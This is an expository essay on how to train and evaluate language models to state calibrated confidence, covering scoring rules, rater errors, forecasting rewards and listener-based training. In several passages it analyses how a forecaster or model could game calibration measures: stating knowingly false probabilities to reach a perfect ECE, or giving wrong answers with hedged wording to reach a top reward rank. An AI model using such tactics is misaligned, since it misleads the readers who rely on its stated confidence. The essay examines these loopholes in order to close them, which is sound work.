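An unsure rater could give a probability instead of a yes or no. If the developer trains the model to minimise the squared difference between its confidence and the rater's probability, the best confidence is the average probability that raters give to such answers. The model therefore learns to be as well or as badly calibrated as the raters. If they average 85% on answers that are right 60% of the time, the model learns to output 85% confidence.

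This is less noisy than using single verdicts. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Later researchers have argued that part of this hard–easy effect is a statistical artefact. A model trained on such raters would be most overconfident where it makes the most mistakes.

Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that teaching forecasters about probability improved their calibration in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. But raters seldom find out whether their verdicts were right, as tournament forecasters eventually do.

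Payment can also encourage raters to overstate their confidence. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that each output was correct, in steps of 25 percentage points. In the programming task, a correct judgement earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75% confidence. A wrong judgement earned $1 with full confidence and $2 with 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater with a 60% chance of being right could therefore expect $5.80 by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Claiming full confidence had the highest expected pay however unsure the rater was. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the reported confidence levels as true probabilities.

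A developer who wants probabilities could pay raters by a proper scoring rule, such as $9 minus $8 times the squared error of their stated probability. A rater who is 75% sure would then expect $7.50 for saying so and $7 for saying either 50% or 100%. This gives raters a reason to report what they believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate. In the reading task, raters marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence after the model was trained, even though their pay didn't depend on confidence.

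An AI judge can also learn to predict human judgements as probabilities. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to state the probability that a person would prefer answer B to answer A. They compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. In the first, they collected ten labels on each of 5,000 comparisons and fine-tuned the model to copy the average. In the second, they collected one label on each of 50,000 comparisons and used the Brier score as a reward.

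Here are the results for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B. Squared error is measured against the share of ten labels that favoured B, and agreement is with the majority:

| Method | Squared error | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 |
| Ten labels each, fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| One label each, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |

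Single labels did better than averages of ten, probably in part because they covered ten times as many comparisons. The training methods also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. For one model, ECE was no better than with prompting, but for the other, Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 0.169 to 0.102.

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so most of the results show how well the judges predict another model's labels. Even with human labels, the judges would, like a reward model, predict preferences rather than correctness.

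### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often raters err can undo the damage. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula that works with any bounded loss. For the Brier score it becomes

loss if approved = [(1 − a)(1 − q)² − bq²] / (1 − a − b)

loss if failed = [(1 − b)q² − a(1 − q)²] / (1 − a − b)

If raters approve 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and reject 5% of right ones (b = 0.05), the correction changes the Brier loss for an answer given with 90% confidence from 0.01 to −0.05 if it is approved, and from 0.81 to 1.18 if it is rejected. When 60% of such answers are right, raters approve 69% of them, and the corrected loss averages 0.33, the same as the ordinary Brier loss with perfect verdicts. The two averages match at every confidence level, so the best confidence is again 60%.

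The correction makes scores noisier because it widens the gap between the scores for approval and failure. In this example, the developer needs about twice as many verdicts to estimate the average loss as precisely as it could with perfect raters. As a + b approaches 1, the verdicts carry almost no information and the noise grows without limit.

The formula also requires raters' error rates to depend only on whether the answer is right. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that earlier theory of this kind doesn't cover errors that vary from item to item. Raters don't meet this requirement if they miss more mistakes in law than in arithmetic, or in confident answers than in hedged ones. A developer could use separate rates for each subject, but would have to measure each one.

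Training can also make the measured error rates out of date. Suppose a developer corrects for a = 46.7%, the rate that Wen and colleagues measured before training with the general reward model, but the true rate rises to 70.2% during training. If the model is right half the time and raters never fail a right answer, its best confidence is 72%. That is closer to the correct 50% than the 85% it would be without correction, but still far too high.

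### Finding the error rates

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need for known error rates as the main practical obstacle and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, instead estimate the rates from how often raters agree. They then apply the correction above to a proper scoring rule and call the corrected rule a surrogate scoring rule.

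Three raters must judge each answer. The illustrative raters with a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, judging answers of which 60% are right, would produce these figures:

- one rater approves 69% of the answers;
- two raters both approve 57.8%;
- three raters all approve 52.5%.

If their verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, two raters would both approve only 47.6% of answers (69% of 69%). The extra agreement shows that they are responding to something in common. Liu and Chen prove that the three figures determine a, b and the share of right answers, provided the developer knows whether more or fewer than half the answers are right. Without knowing that, the developer couldn't tell raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong.

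In tests on seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people in much the same order as scores based on the truth did. *Replication Markets* (2020) used the method to score predictions about scientific claims before anyone knew the truth.

The method's weakness is that it requires raters to make their mistakes independently. If all three make the same mistake because an answer sounds confident, their agreement is counted as accuracy. In the extreme case, where three raters always give the same verdict and approve 69% of the answers, the calculation gives them an error rate of zero and puts the share of right answers at 69%. Adding raters doesn't help if they make the same mistakes.

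Experts can measure the error rates directly by checking a sample of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approach to correct accuracy scores from AI judges:

estimated accuracy = (share approved − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the raters in the example, this gives an accuracy of (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60. By their uncertainty formula, estimating this accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 370 expert-checked answers, half right and half wrong, even with unlimited ordinary verdicts. An expert would need to check about as many to measure accuracy without the raters. The audit is therefore worthwhile mainly if the developer can reuse the error rates to correct many more verdicts during training.

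Reusing error rates from an earlier audit is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates on different models, and a model changes throughout training. Developers would need to repeat the audit as the model changes.

Alternatively, a developer could score confidence only on the answers that experts audit. If the developer picks these at random after the model has answered, the model can't predict which ones an expert will check, so its best policy is to report its confidence honestly on every answer. This method doesn't require the ordinary raters' error rates, and changes in those raters don't affect it. But the experts must be right, and the model learns slowly if they can check only one answer in a hundred.

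### Waiting for events to settle the question

For predictions, the developer can wait for the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and on 100,000 synthetic questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in chronological order and each only once, because repeating them would have taught it the outcomes.

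They tested the forecasts on 1,265 later questions. The trained model's figures come from combining seven forecasts per question:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The model became better calibrated than o1, a leading model at the time, but not as well calibrated as the market. GRPO's usual fault also appeared. With the division by the standard deviation, 39.3% of forecasts were extreme (at most 10% or at least 90%), compared with 7.9% without it.

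The scoring rule matters as much here as with raters. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an earlier method that ranks pairs of forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, so a forecast of 5% beats one of 10% if the event didn't happen. Like a comparison by a rater who knows the truth, this ranking doesn't show how much worse the 10% forecast was.

Scoring forecasts against actual outcomes removes the rater's mistakes, but it means waiting for the events, and each outcome is a noisy guide to the probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) has a model research open questions, then rewards its forecasts once the events are settled. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the delay by using prices from busy prediction markets as the target, and reports better learning than with final outcomes.

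*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes training on market prices instead of outcomes as a trade of variance for bias. A price is steadier than a yes-or-no outcome, but the model learns the market's errors, just as it would learn a rater's. Polymarket's prices have an expected calibration error of 0.043, so they would make a good target. But few people bet on whether a chatbot's answer, such as a summary of a contract, is correct, so most answers still need a rater.

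## Showing raters many answers at once

Calibration is only visible across many answers, so a developer could show a rater 20 or 100 of a model's answers, each with its stated confidence, and ask whether the model is overconfident. This works only if the batch is large enough to reveal miscalibration and raters notice it.

### How many answers are enough?

Ten answers are too few to judge reliably whether a model is calibrated. Suppose a rater sees ten answers, each given with 90% confidence, and calls the model overconfident if two or more are wrong. The rater would wrongly call a calibrated model overconfident 26% of the time. If the model were right on only 80% of such answers, the rater would fail to notice its overconfidence 38% of the time.

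Suppose we want a rater to accuse a calibrated model at most 5% of the time and to catch an overconfident one 80% of the time. If the model's "90%" answers are right with probability p, the rater needs about this many of them:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.9 − p)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| True accuracy of "90%" answers | Chance of two or more errors in ten | Answers needed to tell it from 90% |
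|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | – |
| 85% | 46% | 253 |
| 80% | 62% | 69 |
| 70% | 85% | 20 |
| 60% | 95% | 10 |

The smallest numbers are rough, because the normal curve is continuous and errors come in whole numbers. Raters need few answers to detect gross overconfidence. About 17 "90%" answers would be enough for the invented model from earlier, which was right on 68% of such answers. But halving the gap between confidence and accuracy from ten points to five nearly quadruples the number of answers needed.

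All these figures are for one level of confidence. If the model also gives answers at 70% confidence, those need a separate and larger sample, since telling 70% accuracy from 60% takes about 136 answers. A batch of 100 answers that mixes the two levels is too small to check calibration at either one.

Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem. If a rater sees ten "90%" answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and ten from a model that is right 80% of the time, the calibrated model makes fewer errors in 62% of such comparisons, ties in 21% and makes more in 16%. A rater who only counted errors would also prefer a model that got every "90%" answer right, although that model is underconfident.

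### What people learn from a track record

People can learn a model's habits from experience if the habits are simple. In a game run by Zhou and colleagues, an AI agent called Marvin helped players answer 50 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each of Marvin's answers came with a confident phrase or a hedge. Players who relied on an answer gained a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while those who chose to look it up scored zero for that question. They got feedback after every round. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would have scored zero overall.

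Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged ones always wrong. Players relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and about 1%.

In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, then followed the calibrated pattern for the other 30. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% afterwards. In the underconfident version, where Marvin hedged five right answers, players chose correctly 66% of the time at first but 98% afterwards. Confident errors therefore did more lasting damage than needless hedges. Players who distrusted the confident answers also missed out on points, because even in the miscalibrated rounds two thirds of those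 answers were right, and relying on one earned a third of a point on average.

The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate how well people did, because Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove those who weren't trying. Marvin's wording was also an all-or-nothing signal. People can learn from a few examples that one phrase means "right" and another means "wrong", but they could not tell from 20 rounds whether answers given with "90%" confidence are right 90% or 80% of the time.

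Psychologists found a similar penalty for confident errors in studies of witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues report two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants in one experiment at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two later experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well confidence matches accuracy.

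*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how much this depends on feedback. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an estimate from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their guess. The adviser was either about 95% confident or about 30% confident, and was either right on all five photographs for which feedback could be given or wrong on all five. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

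Here are the ratings from the second study, with 377 participants, for the condition in which everyone learned how accurate each estimate had been. The last column shows what each adviser would earn per answer under RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the Brier loss:

| Adviser | Credibility | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confident, always right | 4.41 | 1.00 |
| 30% confident, always right | 4.27 | 0.51 |
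| 30% confident, always wrong | 2.98 | −0.09 |
| 95% confident, always wrong | 2.39 | −0.90 |

When the advisers' records were known, people ranked them in the same order as a reward designed to produce calibration would. But the sizes of the rewards also matter, because they determine which confidence level earns the most on average. Suppose an adviser's reward were the average rating people gave for its confidence level and outcome. Saying "95%" instead of "30%" would then earn more on average only if the chance of being right were above 81%. In the first study, which used almost the same task with 184 other participants, the threshold was 65%. Under the Brier score it is 62.5%, halfway between the two confidence levels. The 81% depends on a difference of 0.14 points between the two accurate advisers, which could be due to chance. Even so, a developer could hardly base a scoring rule on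 ratings that vary this much between similar experiments.

Without feedback, participants gave confident advisers an average rating of 3.54 and unconfident ones 3.20, whether the advisers' estimates were right or wrong. They also moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's estimate, but only 60% towards an unconfident adviser's.

The third condition is closest to a rater's job, because participants had to pay to find out how accurate the adviser was. Feedback on a photograph cost one lottery ticket, and participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. They bought feedback only 22% of the time. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 42% of the way towards an unconfident adviser's, but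 the adviser's confidence made no difference among those who did buy it. The buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

Raters have to spend time to find out whether an answer is correct. If they behave like these participants, they will check least often when the model sounds most certain, which is when an overconfident model makes its worst mistakes. A developer who wants raters to punish overconfidence in a batch would have to show beside each answer whether it is correct. The advisers in this experiment were also extreme. A calibrated adviser who says "95%" would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts, so participants needed no statistical skill to notice a problem.

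### Several answers to one question

Raters don't need to know the right answer to judge whether a model's answers to the same question agree. The raters for *MetaFaith* did this for 120 questions, seeing three answers from each of two versions of an assistant. They were told to ignore whether the answers were right, but they could treat contradictions among a version's three answers as a sign of the assistant's doubt.

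One version had a short instruction to express uncertainty. The other also had a longer instruction, written by another model, that encouraged it to reflect on how sure it was. Raters preferred the version with both instructions 83% of the time and agreed closely with one another.

When asked who produced the film *Yuva*, GPT-4o-Mini answered "A.R. Rahman" without hedging. Further samples repeated that name several times but also gave Gauri Khan, Subhash Ghai and Mani Ratnam, one of the accepted answers. Only about 40% of the samples supported the first answer. Seeing three answers can still mislead raters. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, all three will be that answer on 22% of questions.

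These ratings measure whether a model's wording matches its consistency, not whether it matches the truth. A model that sounds certain and names the same wrong producer every time would get a perfect rating. *MetaFaith* also scored the match between wording and consistency automatically for 16 models, by comparing how decisive each claim sounded with the share of 20 further samples that supported it. In most models, these scores correlated little with ECE.

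Consistently admitting ignorance can lower a model's score. GPT-4o-Mini repeatedly answered that the authorship of *The New Troy*, which Alexandre Dumas wrote, was uncertain. Because these answers agreed, the automatic measure put the model's confidence at 100% and treated its hedged wording as a mismatch.

*MetaFaith* used the ratings to evaluate a prompt, not to train a model. If a developer trained a model on them, it would learn to express confidence that matches how consistent its answers are. The developer would still need verdicts on correctness to find out how often the consistent answers are right.

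### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

If raters could see thousands of answers, each marked right or wrong, and rated the model only on calibration, a model could still get top marks without helping readers decide which answers to trust. For example, it could give 62% confidence on every answer, as long as its average accuracy was 62% and stayed there.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster doesn't need even that. If it can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence of events occurs. Randomness is essential because an opponent who controlled the weather could otherwise make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time, so that every forecast would be at least 50 points off. But if the forecaster picks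 at random between, say, 49% and 51%, and the opponent has to fix the weather before the draw, the opponent can no longer be sure of making the forecast wrong in this way.

The forecaster must learn each outcome before making later forecasts, but it needs no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that some of the procedures are extremely simple, and conclude that the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

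A calibration test can also reward a forecaster for stating probabilities it knows to be false. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with groups of three events. The first event in each group is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Because coin flips rarely split evenly, its 50% forecasts will usually look slightly miscalibrated.

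A dishonest forecaster can correct the imbalance. It also says 50% for the coin flip. If the event happens, it says 50% for the second event too, knowing that this one won't happen. If the event doesn't happen, it says 0% for the second and 50% for the third, knowing that this one will. Exactly half of the events it gave 50% then happen. With 30 groups, the expected results are:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
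|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.024 | 0.083 |
| Dishonest | 0 | 0.167 |

The dishonest forecaster has a perfect ECE but twice the honest one's Brier score.

A chatbot usually doesn't get a verdict on one answer before giving the next, so it couldn't use this trick. But a model can lower its expected ECE without feedback by giving answers the same confidence even when their chances of being right differ. Suppose a batch contains ten answers with an 80% chance of being right and ten with a 60% chance. If the model gives these honest probabilities, chance errors alone lead to an average ECE of about 0.11. If it gives 70% for all 20, the chance errors cancel out more, and the average ECE is about 0.08. The honest probabilities have the better expected Brier score, 0.20 against 0.21. A rater who judged the batch by comparing confidence with the share of right answers would tend to prefer the less informative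 model.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that none of the calibration measures known before it were truthful, meaning that stating the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error. Several teams have looked for measures that are truthful, or nearly so:

- Haghtalab and colleagues calculate a smoothed calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts and average the results. The forecaster can't tell which past imbalances will count, so it gains little by correcting them. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.
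- Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes along the way, if it must also separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. They get very close by subtracting an allowance for bad luck from a calibration error, counting negative results as zero, and adding a small amount of the Brier score.
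- When all the forecasts come before any outcome, as with a batch of chatbot answers, exact truthfulness is possible. Gokul and colleagues credit earlier work by Hartline and colleagues with showing this.

These measures are all formulas that need the outcome of every forecast, but a person can form an overall impression of a batch without considering every outcome.

### One rating shared among many answers

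The training methods described so far either score each answer separately or have the training program calculate an average over a group. None of them uses a person's rating of a whole batch.

A batch rating would make a weak training signal because it doesn't show which answers raised or lowered it. If a rater gives 100 answers 2 out of 5 for calibration, the training algorithm can only apply the same low score to all of them. Training on that score would discourage a well-judged "60%" as well as a reckless "99%", and ratings of other batches would be needed to distinguish them.

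Suppose an ideal rater's score is exactly the average of the 100 Brier scores. Each answer's confidence then has only a hundredth of its normal effect on the score, while the score's random variation is only ten times smaller than for a single answer. The signal is therefore ten times weaker relative to the noise, and the developer would need about 100 times as many answers to learn as much as from separate scores.

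Real ratings would be even less informative. If 90% of answers are right, 100 independent verdicts carry about 47 bits of information. A rating from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits, and part of that would reflect how strict the rater is.

Batch ratings don't save labour either. To judge calibration, the rater has to find out which answers are right, and at three minutes each, checking 100 answers takes five hours. A proper scoring rule can then turn the verdicts into 100 separate scores with no further work from the rater, while an overall rating produces only one. If an expert or an automatic checker supplies the verdicts, the scores can be calculated without the rater. A rater who skips the checking is judging by tone again and has more text to read.

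A person who looks through a batch of marked answers can still notice patterns that a score doesn't show. For example, most of the confident errors might be about drug doses, or the model might say "probably" about facts it never gets wrong. A developer could respond by collecting more verdicts on drug doses, or by changing the probability that the scoring rule assigns to "probably". An overall judgement is also more practical for choosing between two finished models than for training, because the choice is made once, while training needs a direction for every update.

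While the model is in service, a developer can also use the verdicts to adjust its stated confidence, replacing each figure with the share of earlier answers at that confidence that were right. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the part due to miscalibration, even if the accuracy of answers at a given confidence keeps changing. The method requires someone to keep checking the model's answers.

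## Scoring the decision a reader takes

A student who copies the date of a treaty from a model's answer into an essay gains marks if the date is right and loses marks if it is wrong. If the student looks the date up first, the model's answer doesn't affect their marks. A developer can use these effects to score the model without asking for the student's opinion, because the effects don't depend on whether the student liked the answer or thought the model's stated confidence of 90% sounded reasonable.

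The score has to depend on both the reader's decision and whether the answer was right. A developer who rewarded a model whenever people relied on it would train it to sound certain.

### From decisions to calibration

How sure a reader needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a reader relies on an answer when its stated confidence, c, is above a threshold, t. Relying on the answer gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, while not relying on it scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, as might be true of a figure in a tax return. At 20%, a right answer gains four times as much as a wrong one loses.

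If the answer has probability p of being right, relying on it gains on average

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The reader should therefore rely on the answer when p is above t and ignore it when p is below t. A model that states c = p leads readers to the better choice whatever their threshold.

Now suppose that readers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with thresholds below c rely on the answer, so the average payoff is

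- if the answer is right: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2
- if the answer is wrong: −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2

Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an expected payoff of

pc − c²/2 = p²/2 − (c − p)²/2

which is highest at c = p. Doubling the two payoffs gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is exactly the RLCR reward, so here too the model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

Here is the expected payoff when p is 70%:

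| Stated confidence | Threshold 60% | Threshold 80% | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.245 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.200 |

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and each reader relies on it only if the stated confidence is above their own threshold. Saying "90%" harms only readers with thresholds between 70% and 90%, who rely on the answer when they shouldn't. Saying "50%" harms only readers with thresholds between 50% and 70%, who ignore an answer they should have used.

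A model can't learn to state its exact chance of being right from decisions made at a single threshold. If a reader relies on an answer only when the stated confidence is above 60%, then "70%", "90%" and "100%" all lead to the same decision and the same score. The model therefore learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below 60%. Thresholds have to vary, and the model must not know them when it states its confidence. Otherwise it could say "100%" to any reader whose threshold was below its actual chance of being right. A developer could arrange this by randomly choosing the stakes each rater faces for each answer.

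The thresholds don't have to be evenly spread. Tan and colleagues prove that reporting honest confidence is still the best strategy under any smooth weighting that covers the whole scale. Putting more weight on high thresholds, where mistakes are serious, penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it.

Scoring decisions requires less checking than scoring verdicts, because an answer that nobody relied on scores zero whether it is right or wrong. If the stated probability is 60% and thresholds are evenly spread, 40% of decisions need no verdict. However, the scores are noisier. When an answer's true and stated probabilities are both 70%, the payoff from one random threshold has about twice the variance of the payoff averaged over all thresholds.

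When a model states a number and readers take it at face value, the developer can use the averaged formula and doesn't need readers. Readers become useful when an answer conveys confidence through words, tone or detail. Let r be the confidence that a reader forms from the whole text. The same algebra applies with r in place of c, so the best text leaves the reader with r = p. If readers treat "90%" as though it meant 70%, the model does best to say "90%" about answers that are right 70% of the time. Training would then calibrate readers' beliefs but not the model's stated confidence.

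### Training on a listener's choice

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on whether a listener, another language model called Mistral-7B, accepted their answers. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and the listener gave its probability of accepting each response. They told the listener to ignore what it knew about the subject, but it had difficulty doing so. They therefore also replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, so that the listener would judge mainly by the phrasing.

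A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. The researchers then compared each decision with the known answer and ranked the outcomes:

1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected;
2. right and rejected;
3. wrong and accepted.

This produced about 14,000 preference pairs, which they used to train three models with DPO. With the simulated listener, the AUROC of Mistral-7B's responses rose from 0.54 to 0.74. A version trained only to prefer right answers reached 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener's decision.

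They also tested Mistral-7B on people. Five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had passed a screening task, accepted or rejected answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. After leaving out questions whose answers the workers already knew, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

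People accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model as from the original, and almost as many right ones. The test was small, with five people and fewer than 80 answers per model, but the drop in accepted wrong answers is too large to put down to chance. Some of the drop probably came from the trained model declining to answer. In the automatic test, it declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1% for the original, although no training example had shown it declining. It mostly declined questions that the original model tended to get wrong.

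The method still doesn't reward calibration in the strict sense. It uses one threshold, and it ranks outcomes without giving them point values. If the three ranks were worth 2, 1 and 0 points, the model would score better on average if the listener accepted an answer than if the listener rejected it whenever the answer had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. With 2, 1 and −2 points, the cut-off would be 80%.

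The ranking also places a wrong answer that the listener rejects as high as a right answer that it accepts, so a model could always reach the top rank by giving answers it knew to be wrong and sounding unsure. That doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the questions the models did answer was generally about the same as before. The payoffs in the derivation above close this loophole by giving nothing for a rejected answer.

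Training on a listener's decision also changed the models' tone. When asked for the month Pearl Harbor was attacked, Mistral-7B answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may not enjoy working with a model that answers this way.

### Scoring forecasts made from a long text

A reader may later need any claim in a long answer, often for a decision that nobody foresaw. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore score the reader's forecast instead of a decision. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a question about that topic and, using only the paragraph, assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer.

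A reader's forecast gives more information than a decision, because it implies what the reader would do at every threshold. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model's paragraph leads readers to the true probabilities. The model can express uncertainty in any form that readers understand.

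Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. For the first, they sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 merge them into one summary, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They then trained the model to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with the forecast reward.

The trained model was asked to write about a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. It gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. A model trained only for factual accuracy named only *Treasure Island*, which is right, but it wrote just as confidently when it was wrong.

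No person took part in the training loop. Claude 2 made forecasts from a sample of paragraphs, Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to copy those forecasts, and the copies did the reading during reinforcement learning. People came in only for the final test, on about 1,000 trivia questions:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of people's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
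| Imitating the summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Imitation, then forecast reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the summaries, before any reader's forecast affected the model. The forecast reward then reduced the error by another 0.047 and recovered the lost accuracy.

The error in the top row, 0.404, might be lower in ordinary use, where readers could doubt some of the answers. Readers would get that error by putting 100% on every answer from a model that is right 59.6% of the time. They had little choice, because they were instructed to take the text literally and ignore what they knew.

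Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects, as it was for RLCR. With simulated readers, ECE was 0.21 on school and college science questions and 0.34 on biomedical ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.62 for the model trained for accuracy. When Band and colleagues checked every claim in 500 short biographies, ECE was 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the model trained for accuracy. Accuracy was also higher, but they attribute part of the gain to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

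### Stating the stakes in the question

A model that knows the stakes can make the decision itself, by answering or declining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), so penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. These payoffs are the ones from the derivation divided by 1 − t, so they lead to the same decisions.

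They tested four leading models, since replaced by newer ones, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompts described the rule as partial credit for declining, such as 75% of a point, which gives the same incentive as a penalty of 3. Here are the average scores with a penalty of 1, when the question did and didn't include the rule:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
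| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Knowing the rule helped every model, and in all but one case the models declined more often as the threshold rose. But they didn't decline often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, a model breaks even only if 90% of the answers it gives are right. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold would score above zero on average.

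Ordinary accuracy scores hide this problem. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When told in the question that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

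Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered ordinary accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason to drop it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

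The experiment tests models without training them. Wu and colleagues tried training a model on thresholds given in the prompt, but it didn't learn when to decline until they switched to stated confidence. Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If the model states its confidence instead, readers can apply whatever threshold they have.

### Words mean different things to different readers

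To score the biographies, Band and colleagues needed to convert words into probabilities. They gave Claude 2 a list from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten, which puts "likely" at 75%, "good chance" at 65%, "possible" at 30% and "unlikely" at 15%. These are consensus values, and an individual reader may interpret the words differently.

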